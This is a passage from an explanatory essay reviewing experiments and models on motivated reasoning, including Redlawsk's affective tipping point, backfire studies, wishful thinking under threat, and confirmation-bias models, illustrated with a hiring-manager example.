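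Redlawsk (2002), in *Hot Cognition or Cool Consideration?*, reported this pattern among 99 people in New Jersey who took part in a mock presidential primary. About half, chosen at random, knew from the start that they would have to justify their vote and list everything they remembered. For about 22 minutes, headlines about six invented politicians came and went on a screen, and participants clicked on the ones they wanted to read. Redlawsk interrupted two-thirds of them with a poll asking whom they would vote for. After the vote, participants rated the politicians from 0 to 100, then reviewed each item they had read and said whether it had made them feel good or bad about the politician.

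Among people who had not been warned that they would have to justify themselves, the 13 who had seen bad news about their choice in the poll gave that politician an average rating of 86, while the 20 who had seen none gave 77. Among people who had been warned, the seven who had seen bad news gave an average of 69, and the 22 who had seen none gave 78. Redlawsk concluded that voters who judge politicians as they go along defend their early favourite, and that voters who expect to justify themselves are more even-handed.

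The groups are tiny, and the difference between the warned and unwarned participants is not quite significant (p = 0.069). Participants also chose what to read, and they made about a quarter of their clicks on the politician they ended up voting for, compared with a sixth if they had clicked evenly. Someone who was very keen on a politician would therefore read more about them and be more likely to come across something bad. Nobody rated the politicians before the end, so the ratings of 86 and 77 come from different people and don't show that anyone's opinion rose.

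### The mock primary

In *The Affective Tipping Point*, Redlawsk, Civettini and Emmerson (2010) tested whether voters who at first resist bad news about a favourite eventually give in, and how much bad news it takes. They recruited 207 people in eastern Iowa and kept 189, after dropping those who didn't finish, didn't take the task seriously, or read unusually little or much. Each person had 25 minutes to learn about four invented politicians from their own party. Participants rated all four from 0 to 100 after about 7, 13 and 20 minutes, and again after voting.

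The politician with the highest rating in the first poll became the favourite. From then on, the computer randomly selected whether each new item about the favourite would clash with the participant's own views. For items that clashed, it assigned the favourite the available position furthest from the participant's. For example, a participant who supported abortion rights might learn that the favourite opposed them. Participants could not tell from a headline whether the item would clash, so they could not avoid bad news by choosing headlines carefully.

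The researchers randomly set the chance of a clash at 0, 10, 20, 40 or 80%. But most people hold a mixture of views, and even a consistently liberal politician will sometimes disappoint a liberal voter, so participants in every group saw some unplanned bad news.

| Planned share of bad news | People | Average share they met | Favourite's rating by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37 | 15.5% | Rose slightly |
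| 10% | 37 | 24.2% | Rose slightly |
| 20% | 34 | 34.3% | No significant change |
| 40% | 43 | 39.3% | Fell |
| 80% | 38 | 74.6% | Fell |

To find the point at which ratings turn, Redlawsk and colleagues needed the effect of the bad news people actually met. That share depended partly on what each person chose to read, so they used the random groups to predict it and related the change in rating to the prediction. With x as the percentage of bad news, the fitted curve is:

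change in rating = 1.207x − 0.055x² + 0.0005x³ + a constant and controls

The favourite's rating rises with the share of bad news until that share reaches 13.4%, when the rating is about 7 points higher than with no bad news. It then falls, returning to its starting level at about 28%. The researchers call the peak the affective tipping point. They suggest that voters defend a favourite against a little bad news, but that a lot of it makes them anxious enough to start paying proper attention.

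### Reading time, memory and anxiety

Participants read bad news slightly more slowly. A typical reader took 9.2 seconds over a 30-word item about the favourite if it was unwelcome and 8.6 seconds if it was welcome. That fits the idea that people argue with unwelcome claims, but people also slow down for anything unexpected.

After the vote, participants wrote down everything they could remember about each politician. Those who had seen a little bad news about their favourite listed more good things about that politician than any other group, even those who had seen the least. Redlawsk and colleagues take this as a sign that people respond to bad news by recalling what they like about the favourite. They don't report testing whether the differences between the groups' averages could be due to chance.

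The researchers also measured how distressed, nervous or irritable people felt before and after the experiment. These feelings did not change in the group that saw the least bad news. In the other groups they rose with the amount of bad news, except that they rose less in the group that saw the most. This group also found the vote easier and felt more confident about it, perhaps because most had given up on their favourite. Fewer than 20% voted for the politician they had first preferred.

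Participants reported their feelings only at the start and the end, so the results can't show that anxiety came before the drop in ratings. The researchers tried to create anxiety directly by telling a random half of the participants that future funding depended on their performance, but the instruction was too weak to produce the reaction they wanted. The evidence that anxiety caused the drop is therefore that it rose and fell at roughly the right amounts of bad news.

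### Is there really a tipping point?

The evidence is thin for the surprising part of the tipping-point claim, that a little bad news is better for a favourite than none. The initial rise depends on the first term of the equation, 1.207, which has a standard error of 0.712 (p = 0.09). The three groups with the least bad news did not differ significantly from one another.

The estimated peak of 13.4% also lies below the range that the random groups cover, because even the group that was supposed to meet no bad news met 15.5% on average. Some people met less, and 18 met none, but this was not due to chance alone. People whose views closely match one politician's will meet less bad news than people with mixed views, and they may respond to it differently. The left-hand side of the curve, where a favourite gains from bad news, therefore comes mostly from the shape that the researchers chose to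 fit.

That shape is also a problem at the other end. The published coefficients, which are rounded, put the point where the curve turns upwards again at about 60%. Beyond that, a favourite's rating would recover as the news got worse. Redlawsk and colleagues suggest that participants had by then lost interest and were reading about other politicians. This could explain why a rating stopped falling, but not why it would rise.

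A different model gives a different answer. In an earlier analysis of the same 189 people, Emmerson (2006), in *The Tipping Point*, estimated how much the favourite's rating changed between the second and third polls:

change in rating = 2.12 − 0.079 × percentage of bad news

The equation reaches zero at 26.9%, about twice the later estimate. Emmerson treats that as the tipping point, but the equation is a straight line and has no tipping point. Each extra percentage point of bad news lowers the rating by the same amount, however much the person has already seen.

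A break-even point like this doesn't imply that people protect their favourite. Someone who sees 27% bad news also sees 73% that is not bad. Suppose all of that 73% is welcome, and each welcome item adds one point to a rating while each unwelcome item subtracts 2.7. The rating will be almost unchanged, although this voter counts bad news far more heavily than good. Expectations also matter, because a voter who expects any politician to disappoint them on one issue in four has good reason to think better of one who disappoints them on only one in seven.

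Neither account explains why people who had seen a little bad news would like the favourite more than people who had seen none, but that part of the curve has the weakest evidence.

### A threshold or a slow slide?

Even if bad news doesn't help a favourite, people might ignore it up to some point and then respond to it, or they might respond to all of it, but weakly. Suppose the manager from earlier, who starts out 60% sure that an applicant is good, sees a run of low test scores, each right 75% of the time.

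| Low scores so far | Bayesian | Gives every score half weight | Ignores two scores, then counts each new one fully | Ignores two scores, then counts them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 33% | 46% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 14% | 33% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 5% | 22% | 33% | 5% |
| 4 | 2% | 14% | 14% | 2% |

After four low scores, a manager who gives every score half weight and one who ignored the first two are both at 14%. An experimenter who compared only their opinions before any low scores and after four could not tell them apart. They differ most after two, when the first manager is at 33% and the second is still at 60%. A manager who set scores aside and later counted them all at once would be easier to spot, because their opinion would drop sharply after one score no stronger than the others.

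In a small experiment, a steady decline can easily look like a threshold. Emmerson's figures imply that individual changes in rating between the first two polls had a standard deviation of about 14 points. With around 36 people in a group, the difference between two group averages has a standard error of more than 3 points. If ratings fell steadily and the 80% group ended 10 points below the 0% group, the 10% and 20% groups should end only about 1.5 and 3 points below the 0% group, given the bad news they actually encountered. The 0%, 10% and 20% groups would look the same, as they did in the mock primary. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference, the researchers would have needed about 350 people in each group.

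The 40% group's ratings look more like a sharp drop past some threshold than a steady decline as bad news accumulates. On average, this group saw only 5 percentage points more bad news than the 20% group, but its ratings fell significantly further. The drop was not detectably smaller than the 80% group's. However, the evidence is one comparison among many in a sample of 189, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons.

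A better test would randomly vary how many pieces of bad news people see, including a group that sees none, and ask for their opinion after each piece. It would also keep the good news the same, unlike in the mock primary, where each extra piece of bad news replaced one that would probably have been welcome. The order would have to vary too, because even people without a favourite can react strongly to a signal that breaks a run of similar ones.

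The hiring experiment meets several of these conditions, though its evaluators showed no sign of wanting any particular candidate to do well. After one negative signal, they lowered the favoured candidate's standing only slightly less than they should have. People who ignored bad news until it piled up would have barely lowered it.

### Do people move away from unwelcome evidence?

If a little bad news made people like a favourite more, that would be backfire, where evidence pushes people further from the conclusion it supports. Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, trace the idea to a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper. Students who read mixed evidence on whether the death penalty deters crime reported becoming surer of their original view, whichever it was. In 2006, Taber and Lodge found that many students held stronger views on gun control and affirmative action after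 seeing heated arguments from both sides. In 2010, Nyhan and Reifler reported that correcting a false claim about Iraqi weapons made some conservatives believe it more.

Later, larger studies mostly failed to find backfire. Wood and Porter tested corrections on 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,000 people, and beliefs moved towards the facts. Guess and Coppock found no backfire in three large survey experiments, one of which presented information about gun safety days after a mass shooting in Orlando. In a 2023 book, Coppock concluded from many such experiments that people on opposite sides of an issue move in the same direction, and by about the same amount, when they receive the same information. This is called parallel persuasion. Two groups can move in parallel and remain as far apart as before, so continued disagreement does not show that either ignored the evidence.

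Kim (2025), in *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts*, tested whether people can dismiss weak evidence but not strong evidence. In a 2016 study, 1,514 Americans read either an unrelated message or an article about the Affordable Care Act (Obamacare). Some articles argued that the law was slowing the growth of health costs, and others that it was speeding it up. The evidence was either strong, such as large differences in national data, or weak, such as small differences or local figures.

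Unwelcome articles moved both Democrats and Republicans towards the evidence, even when the evidence was weak. Kim estimated this effect for each party, with weak and strong evidence, on both beliefs about costs and opinions of the law, and all eight estimates were significant. If people resisted bad news until it reached a threshold, the weak articles should not have moved those who disliked their message. Strong evidence moved people further, without changing the balance between the parties. On average, the articles reduced the gap between the parties' opinions of the law by about 4 points on a 100-point scale.

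The effects of unwelcome articles did not fade faster than those of welcome ones, either. Both had mostly disappeared after 80 and 160 days. In Zimmermann's study, by contrast, participants retained good news about their own intelligence for a month but not bad news. This may be because people care more about thinking well of themselves than about their view of a health care law.

These results don't rule out a threshold. Each article contained four pieces of evidence, so even the weak articles may have been enough to cross a low threshold. The participants were also judging a law, and people may be more loyal to a politician. But in the mock primary, participants had known their invented favourite for seven minutes, while many Americans had been arguing about Obamacare for years. If attachment produces resistance, people should have resisted the health care articles more than the bad news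 about the invented candidate.

### When the evidence comes with insults

Kim did find resistance in a second experiment, with 4,506 people in 2018. Some participants first wrote about why they were dissatisfied with their own party, while others wrote about why they preferred it and what they disliked about the other one. The second task made the gap between participants' feelings towards the two parties 6 to 7 points wider on a 100-point scale. Participants then read either an unrelated message or an article for or against the law. The articles came in civil and uncivil versions with the same evidence. One uncivil article in favour of the law called Republicans in Washington "idiotic".

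Kim classes the situation as non-hostile when the article was civil and the reader had just criticised their own party, and as hostile otherwise. The table shows how many points people's opinion of the law moved toward the article's position.

| Situation | Welcome article | Unwelcome article |
|---|---|---|
| Not hostile | 4 | 6 |
| Hostile | 7 | 3 |

Hostility halved the effect of unwelcome evidence and nearly doubled the effect of welcome evidence. In the non-hostile situation, opinions moved about as far as they would have under Bayes' rule, according to a simulation. In the hostile situations they did not, and the parties ended up about 5 points further apart than if they had read nothing about the law. Unwelcome evidence still moved people in the direction it supported on average, but in some hostile conditions it had no effect. For instance, a civil article in favour of the law did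 not move Republicans who had written about what they disliked in the Democrats, though it moved other Republicans by 6 points.

Because chance decided who felt more hostile, differences in knowledge or values can't explain these results, which makes them better evidence for a motive than most political studies provide. The uncivil articles are harder to interpret, because nobody read insults without evidence. The insults alone may have pushed the parties apart, whatever evidence came with them. In *Us vs Them*, Gennaioli, Schwerter and Tabellini (2026) found in a sample of 12,960 Americans that drawing attention to an economic or cultural conflict increased political disagreement by 8 to 35%, without any news. The writing task is less open to this objection, because it did not change opinions of the law among people who then read the unrelated message.

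Velez and Liu set out to make backfire as likely as possible. Defenders of the idea had long argued that experimenters chose issues participants didn't care enough about. In *The Fairest Test*, Velez recalls expecting this objection from the researchers who had taught him. So he and Liu asked each person for an issue they cared about deeply and had a language model, GPT-3, write arguments against their position.

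| Experiment | People | Arguments against the person's view | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,782 | Short and civil | No change in strength of opinion |
| 2 | 1,137 | Short and civil | Certainty fell by up to 0.18 on a 9-point scale |
| 3 | 2,000 recruited | A passionate but civil paragraph | Strength of opinion fell by 0.51 on a 7-point scale |
| 4 | 2,017 | A hostile paragraph | Willingness to defend the view rose by 0.19, and to bear costs for it by 0.18 |
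| 5 | 1,922 | A civil or a hostile paragraph | Civil: willingness to defend fell by 0.22. Hostile: willingness to bear costs rose by 0.20 |

In Velez and Liu's first two experiments, the comparison group read only supporting arguments, and in the last three it read an unrelated text. The hostile paragraphs attacked the participant's position directly. One told a supporter of free public universities that it was time to "stop expecting handouts".

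The early experiments had little chance of detecting backfire because participants were already so sure of their views. In the first, average certainty was 97 out of 100, and 71% of people gave the maximum. Velez and Liu therefore switched to measures that left more room for scores to rise, asking whether people would defend their view in public or make sacrifices for it. They introduced hostile arguments at the same time, so the fourth experiment alone can't show which change mattered. The fifth used the new measures for both kinds of argument.

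Its results only partly support the summary that civil arguments moderate people and hostile ones harden them. The hostile paragraph had made people more willing to defend their view in the fourth experiment, but it did not do so here (−0.02, with a standard error of 0.09). It did make them more willing to bear costs, but the civil paragraph had an effect in the same direction about half as large (0.09, with a standard error of 0.07). The two differed most clearly in their effect on willingness to defend, which the civil paragraph lowered and the hostile one barely changed.

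People who have just been insulted may also want to defend a view without becoming more confident that it is right. The new measures capture what people would do to support an opinion, and they can rise while the probability a person assigns to a claim stays the same or falls.

On this evidence, the tone of bad news affects people's resistance more reliably than the amount does. The mock primary took place within a single party and contained no attacks on the participants, and the larger studies find that people move towards unwelcome evidence under those conditions. None of these experiments varied both tone and amount, so we can't tell whether people who feel attacked would resist a little bad news but be persuaded by a lot.

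## How could a wish weaken contrary evidence?

The favoured candidate here is whatever answer a person wishes were true. A manager who wants an applicant to be good reads the same poor reference as everyone else, so the wish can change the conclusion only if the manager treats the reference differently, such as by checking it harder, reading it more kindly or holding on to a hopeful belief because it is pleasant. Each habit would produce a different pattern of responses to good news, bad news and mixtures of the two.

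### Checking bad news harder than good

Suppose the manager accepts high scores without question but looks for something wrong with every low one, such as a noisy room or a badly worded question. Half the time, the manager finds an excuse and ignores the score. After high scores alone, this manager believes what a neutral manager would. After one low score, the manager's belief is 60% with an excuse and 33% without one. The average is 47%, compared with 33% under Bayes' rule. The belief gets more protection with every low score, because each one gives the manager another chance to find an excuse.

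Uneven scrutiny therefore leads people to discount bad news without inflating good news. The evaluators in the hiring experiment did the same with no apparent wish, so we can't tell from the pattern alone whether a wish is involved. The prediction also holds only if good news deserves to be taken at face value. If a glowing reference is careless, a neutral manager would notice and mark it down, but a hopeful manager who doesn't check will give it too much weight.

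The best-known evidence comes from Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*. They surveyed 151 Stanford students and picked 48 with firm views on the death penalty, half for it and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. For each study, the students first saw a card with the result, then read the method, some criticisms and the researchers' replies. Guess and Coppock (2020), in the appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash*, repeated the procedure online with 118 people in 2014. The table shows how well people thought each study had been done, on a scale from −8 to 8.

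| Readers | Welcome study | Unwelcome study |
|---|---|---|
| 1979, supporters of the death penalty | 1.5 | −1.6 |
| 1979, opponents | −0.3 | −2.1 |
| 2014, supporters | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| 2014, opponents | 2.3 | −0.6 |

All four groups rated the welcome study higher. But neither experiment included people without a view, so we can't tell whether readers marked the unwelcome study down or the welcome one up.

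After seeing only the result, supporters in the 1979 study said the unwelcome study had moved them 0.7 points against the death penalty, and opponents said the study unwelcome to them had moved them 0.4 points in favour. After reading the details and criticisms, supporters said the same study had left them 0.7 points more in favour, and opponents said 0.9 points more against. This fits uneven scrutiny well, because students resisted only when they had something to criticise. The 2014 results support it less, because readers did not move towards the unwelcome result even at the start, and supporters hardly changed their answer after reading the details.

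The students in the 1979 study judged how much their own minds had changed, which people do poorly. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found in four studies that people favoured essays on their own side, and that those who favoured them more reported larger changes of attitude. But Guess and Coppock report that no replication that compared opinions measured before and after has found the two sides moving apart. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, which Guess and Coppock count among the replications, found that mixed evidence occasionally pushes people from a moderate view to an extreme one. They counted these people separately from those who started with no view and formed one.

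The 1979 design also had no comparison group, since every student read both studies. Guess and Coppock therefore randomly varied how many studies people read on each side, from none to two, and asked how sure they were, on a seven-point scale, that the death penalty reduces crime. Among liberals, each study finding deterrence raised the answer by 0.30 points and each study finding no deterrence lowered it by 0.18. Among conservatives, the figures were 0.11 and 0.50. If liberals tend to hope that the death penalty doesn't work and conservatives that it does, both groups moved further after the unwelcome studies. This is probably partly because each group started nearer its own end of the scale, so unwelcome results were more surprising and answers had more room to move in that direction. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that readers throw out half of the unwelcome evidence,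 and people can evidently call a study poor and still learn from it.

In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) had participants rate arguments about gun control and affirmative action. As they read, participants accepted arguments for their own side without much thought and came up with objections to the others. The politically knowledgeable did this most. Taber and Lodge compare them to scientists who accept a result that confirms their hypothesis but recode the variables when a result doesn't.

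People may also keep searching as long as they dislike the answer. As Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes, Ditto and Lopez (1992) told people a saliva test would show whether they had a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put a drop of saliva on a paper strip and watched for the colour to change. Some believed a change meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they were ill. The strip never changed, and people hoping for a change waited longer before they accepted the result. In another experiment, people judged a student by turning over cards of information one at a time. They kept turning when they liked the student, but Decision Science News reports that they soon stopped when they didn't.

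A person can search unevenly and still weigh all the evidence correctly. Suppose two managers each think an applicant has a 60% chance of being good. One likes the applicant and orders a second test only after a low score. The other dislikes the applicant and orders a second test only after a high score. If both follow Bayes' rule, each manager's beliefs average 60% over many such applicants, but the first ends up thinking the applicant is more likely good than not in 74% of cases, and the second in 55%. Neither has discounted any evidence. The first manager would be discounting evidence if they dismissed a low score as a fluke because the second score was high, and so ended up 82% confident that the applicant was good instead of 60%.

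### How far can people stretch the evidence?

Kunda (1990), in *The case for motivated reasoning*, argued that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only if they can construct a justification that seems reasonable. A wish affects which memories, rules and comparisons come to mind, and the person has to build the justification from these. This requirement would help explain why people still accept some bad news.

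This limit implies that protection should shrink as evidence becomes clearer. A lukewarm reference could reasonably mean anything from "no information" to "as bad as a low test score". A hopeful manager can choose the kindest reading and ignore it, which leaves the candidate's log odds 1.10 higher than the harshest reading would. A low score on a test known to be right 75% of the time has only one defensible reading, so the manager can't soften it. Vague praise can also be read generously, so this account predicts that people inflate unclear good news as well as discount unclear bad news. A manager can point to a single good score in a mixed history, but should eventually run out of excuses if every score is low. This is one way to get the tipping point that Redlawsk and colleagues looked for.

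The most direct test is *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024). In the first experiment, 60 people in Amsterdam saw a striped pattern for 150 milliseconds and said whether it tilted left or right. If it tilted in one of those directions, there was a one in three chance of an electric shock to the wrist within the next few seconds. The answer had no effect on the shock, so people could only lose money by fooling themselves. Later experiments replaced the shock with a loss of money. The researchers measured wishful thinking as the gap between accuracy on safe patterns and accuracy on threatening ones, and found it in every experiment. Across the first four, people were right about 78% of safe patterns and 70% of threatening ones.

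The gap was also larger for harder patterns in all four experiments, as Kunda's limit predicts. But accuracy is a percentage, so a pull of constant strength would produce a larger gap near 50%. The last two columns below give approximate gaps in log odds, calculated from the averages implied by the published results.

| Task and threat | People | Gap in accuracy | Gap in log odds, easiest patterns | Gap in log odds, hardest patterns |
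|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tilted pattern, electric shock | 60 | 4 points | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| One tilted pattern, loss of 10p or £5 | 221 | 17 points | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Eight tilted patterns in a row, loss of £1 | 426 | 4 points | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Mostly red or mostly blue dots, loss of £1 | 407 | 8 points | 0.57 | 0.45 |

With a single tilted pattern, the wish's pull seems to have been stronger when the pattern was harder to judge. In the other two tasks, the pull stayed about the same or shrank slightly as difficulty increased, and people made more wishful mistakes on hard patterns only because the evidence against the wish was weaker. Clear evidence protects people from wishful errors in either case, but only the first two experiments suggest that it weakens the wish's pull rather than outweighing it.

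Hu and Papadokonstantaki, by contrast, found no asymmetry when people didn't know how accurate their feedback was. This may be because the evidence was unclear in a different way. In Engelmann and colleagues' tasks, people were unsure which answer the pattern supported, so they could see what they hoped to see. People who receive feedback of unknown accuracy still know whether it is good or bad, which leaves less room for wishful interpretation. Nobody has directly compared the two kinds of uncertainty.

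### Choosing the explanation that suits

The same evidence often supports different conclusions, depending on how one explains it. A rise in recorded crime could mean more crime or better policing. Qiao recreated this ambiguity in a laboratory task with 193 Purdue University students. A computer chose an urn, labelled X or Y, from one of two carts and drew a ball. Students knew the contents of every urn and that the two carts were equally likely to be used. They saw only the ball's colour, then gave the probability that it came from an X urn.

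In one problem, purple balls made up 70% of Cart A's X urn and 25% of its Y urn. In Cart B, they made up 35% of the X urn and 85% of the Y urn. A purple ball therefore makes X 74% likely if it came from Cart A, but only 29% likely if it came from Cart B. Under Bayes' rule, a student should average the two, giving slightly more weight to Cart B because purple is more common there, and answer 49%. A student who instead relies only on the cart that best explains the ball will choose Cart B and answer 29%.

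Qiao models a wish for X as a factor that multiplies the odds of X and also makes a cart that favours X seem to fit better. As the factor grows to 1.7, the averaging student's belief in X rises gradually from 49% to 62%. The belief of the student who relies on one cart rises from 29% to 41%, then jumps to 83% when the student switches to Cart A. An orange ball would make the same student switch from Cart A to Cart B, because orange favours X there. This student therefore counts a ball of either colour as evidence for X.

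To create the wish, Qiao paid students an extra 20 tokens, worth 13 cents, whenever the ball came from an X urn. The students answered 27 questions with this stake and 27 without it, in random order. Based on the answers without a stake, Qiao classified 132 students as averaging, 33 as relying on the best-fitting cart and 28 as sticking to the starting probability.

The stake raised the reported probability of X by 1.7 percentage points overall. The increase was 8.4 points among the students who relied on one cart and 0.5 points among the averagers, and the averagers' increase could be chance. When Qiao allowed the groups to differ in how carelessly they answered, the classification put 63 students in the one-cart group, and the effects were 4.9 points for that group and 0.1 points for the averagers.

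In seven of the nine problems, the best-fitting cart makes X look less likely than the other cart does. Some students may have landed in the one-cart group partly because they happened to give low answers to the neutral questions. Their answers to the other questions would then tend to be higher even without a stake. Using 27 answers per person reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Qiao also expected the stake to matter more in problems where a weaker wish can make someone switch carts. The estimates lean that way, but none is statistically significant. Students reported only their final beliefs, so the switching is an inference, though a plausible one. Of seven students who had clearly relied on the best-fitting cart in the problem above, six jumped close to the answers that the other cart implies.

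### The pleasure of hopeful beliefs

None of these accounts explains why anyone would want to be wrong. In *Optimal Expectations* (2005), the economists Brunnermeier and Parker suggested that people enjoy looking forward to good outcomes, so a hopeful belief gives them pleasure before they learn the truth. Such a belief also leads to worse decisions, and the best belief, on their account, balances the pleasure against the harm from those decisions.

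A little optimism always brings more pleasure than harm, because a slightly wrong belief rarely changes a decision for the worse. Suppose each point of extra confidence gives 20 units of pleasure, and the harm from bad decisions equals the square of the error. Being 1 point too hopeful then brings 20 units of pleasure and 1 of harm. Being 10 points too hopeful brings 200 units of pleasure and 100 of harm, the largest net gain available. At 20 points, the pleasure and the harm are equal.

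In this simple version, the ideal amount of optimism does not depend on which way the evidence pointed. People would be equally over-hopeful before any news and after good or bad news, so they would not update asymmetrically. The account does predict that people will be more realistic when mistakes have worse consequences. It also fits Drobner's finding that people gave bad news its proper weight when they expected to learn the truth soon.

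Engelmann and colleagues started from a model of this kind, but added that deceiving oneself takes mental effort, and takes more when the evidence is clear. The model predicts that people will deceive themselves less when accuracy pays better, more when the threat is worse, and less when the evidence is clear. Only the last prediction held up. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 5 pence to £10 made people concentrate harder but did not reduce wishful thinking overall. Raising the possible loss from 10 pence to £5 made them more anxious but increased the gap in accuracy by only 2.7 points, which was not statistically significant. According to *Persuading a Wishful Thinker* (2020), Coutts also found evidence that self-deception is psychologically taxing in itself, apart from the harm done by the bad choices it leads to.

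Whether people dread a loss or hope for a gain seems to matter more than the amount at stake. In a fifth experiment, Engelmann and colleagues gave 300 people £16, from which they lost 50 pence for each threatening pattern. Another 300 started with nothing and gained 50 pence for each favourable pattern, so both groups could expect the same earnings. The first group was 14 points more accurate on safe patterns than on threatening ones. The second leaned about 5 points towards pessimism, perhaps because cautious people hedged, as they could in Barron's experiment. This explanation is supported by the fact that the tendency was small and insignificant among people who said they liked taking risks. Barron's £10 urn and Coutts's $80 prize may have had so little effect because both experiments offered people something to hope for and nothing to dread.

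Changing one's mind may itself be unpleasant. *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (Hyland and Albarracin, 2025) models a person who weighs the usefulness of a belief against the effort of moving to it, which grows with the distance from the old belief. The paper includes social pressures, such as the fear of seeming disloyal, and cites research in which American partisans greatly overestimated how badly their own side would react to dissent. If the effort depends only on distance, it slows people down after good and bad news alike, which produces conservatism. It protects a favoured belief only when that belief is also more useful or comfortable than the alternative.

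Gottlieb's *Will You Never Learn* (2010) applies the trade-off to a long series of signals. After each bad signal, the person in the model either takes it realistically or explains it away, and later remembers only that interpretation. Early on, a signal might change what the person will do, so realism is worth the discomfort. As signals accumulate, the person becomes convinced of which course is right, so one more signal is unlikely to change it and explaining away bad news does almost no harm. People who start with a run of good news therefore come to dismiss bad news, those who start with a run of bad news get stuck in pessimism, and neither group ever learns the whole truth.

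The table compares three hopeful managers who see scores that are right 75% of the time. The first finds an excuse for half of all low scores, so the table gives averages for this manager. The second always overestimates the log odds that the candidate is good by 0.5. The third follows a simple version of Gottlieb's account and explains away low scores once more than 80% sure that the candidate is good.

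| Scores | Bayesian | Excuses half the low scores | Always too hopeful | Explains low scores away once convinced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 71% | 60% |
| One high | 82% | 82% | 88% | 82% |
| One low | 33% | 47% | 45% | 33% |
| High, then low | 60% | 71% | 71% | 82% |
| Low, then high | 60% | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Two low | 14% | 35% | 22% | 14% |

After one low score, the first two managers differ by only 2 points, but the second was already too confident before seeing any scores. Only the third is affected by the order of the scores. Existing experiments fit the third manager poorly. Möbius and colleagues found a gap between good and bad news at the very first signal, when nobody should yet be convinced. Coutts's students gave little weight to a signal that contradicted two earlier ones, but they did the same for dice, and he did not attribute it to a wish. Gottlieb's assumption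 that people remember the interpretation better than the signal has more support, since Zimmermann found that people at first took bad news about themselves into account but stopped doing so within a month.

### Do people reason their way there?

Scrutiny seems to take effort, so if people reject bad news by thinking up objections to it, distracting or hurrying them should make them accept it. If they reject it automatically, distraction should make no difference.

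Researchers in London tested this with the task in which people estimate their risk of misfortunes such as a burglary, see the average risk and estimate again. In the first experiment, 49 people sometimes had to memorise a password-like code while they read the average. They learned less when distracted, changing their estimates by 8.4 points instead of 10.2, but they still changed them more after good news than after bad, by about the same margin. Distracting people while they gave their second estimate had no effect either. In a third experiment, people saw the average for half a second instead of four seconds, and the preference for good news was just as large.

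These results suggest that people can discount bad news without arguing against it, but they come from the method that Shah and colleagues criticised. If part of the preference for good news comes from how researchers sort the news and measure the change, distracting participants wouldn't remove that part, because it doesn't come from their thinking. The shock experiments don't have this problem, and they also suggest an automatic process. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that self-deception carries no penalty up to a limit set by the quality of the evidence and is impossible beyond it, so people don't weigh the penalty when they deceive themselves.

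Taber and Lodge's participants did argue, and the most knowledgeable were the most biased. But thinking harder reduced bias in Engelmann and colleagues' dot task, where people could take up to 40 seconds and count if they wished. Those who never counted were right 73% of the time, while the few who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed almost no wishful thinking. Higher pay also reduced wishful thinking among people who sometimes counted, apparently because it led them to look more carefully. Both findings could be true, because working harder at counting dots gives people clearer evidence, while working harder at an argument about gun control may only make them better at finding fault with it.

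## Can the same pattern arise without any wish?

The evaluators in the hiring experiment discounted bad scores for favoured candidates even though they earned nothing extra when a candidate passed. In several models from economics and psychology, expectations alone lead people to discount evidence in this way. The favoured candidate in most of these models is whichever answer a person currently thinks more likely, whereas in the hiring experiment it is a person from the stronger of two groups.

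### Misreading whatever contradicts the current view

*First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) presents one of the first formal models of confirmation bias in economics. A person starts out undecided between two answers and receives a series of signals. Once the person leans towards one answer, they misread some of the signals against it as signals for it, but they read signals for it correctly. They then apply Bayes' rule to what they think they have seen, unaware that they have misread anything.

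Suppose a manager is 50% sure that an applicant is good, and test scores are right 75% of the time. A high first score raises the manager's belief to 75%. From then on, the manager mistakes 40% of low scores for high ones.

If the applicant is good, 75% of the scores are high and the manager misreads 40% of the other 25% as high, so the manager sees a high score 85% of the time. If the applicant is poor, 25% of the scores are high and the manager misreads 40% of the other 75%, so the manager sees a high score 55% of the time. A score that looks high is therefore about 1.5 times (85/55) as likely to come from a good applicant as from a poor one, but the manager treats it as three times as likely.

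The manager gives the correct weight to a score that looks low. The misreading only turns low scores into high ones, so any score that looks low is low. The manager sees one 15% of the time if the applicant is good and 45% of the time if the applicant is poor, which is a ratio of 1/3, just as the manager assumes.

Two managers can therefore remember the same number of high and low scores, and hold the same belief, after receiving very different evidence. The last column shows what someone who knew about the misreading would conclude.

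| Scores as the manager saw them | Manager's belief | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|
| High, high, high, low, low | 75% | 44% |
| Low, low, high, high, high | 75% | 85% |

The manager in the first row favoured the applicant throughout and may have misread the second and third scores. The manager in the second row doubted the applicant at first and may have misread a high score as a low one, so the case for the applicant is stronger than it seems to that manager. Rabin and Schrag conclude that people who have recently changed their minds tend to be too unsure of their new view. On average, though, people are too sure, because they have usually held their current view for most of the time they were collecting evidence.

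### When a wrong first impression becomes certainty

Now suppose the first score was misleading, and the manager favours an applicant who is actually poor. Of the scores still to come, 25% will be high by accident, and the manager will misread 40% of the remaining 75%. So 55% of the new scores will seem to support the mistake. If signals are right with probability r, and a person misreads contrary ones with probability q, the share that seems to support a wrong belief is:

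(1 − r) + q × r

This exceeds one half when q is greater than 1 − 1/(2r). For signals that are right 75% of the time, the threshold is 1 − 1/1.5, or one third. A person who favours the wrong answer will always abandon it eventually if q is below the threshold, but if q is above it, they may become more and more certain of the wrong answer, however much evidence arrives.

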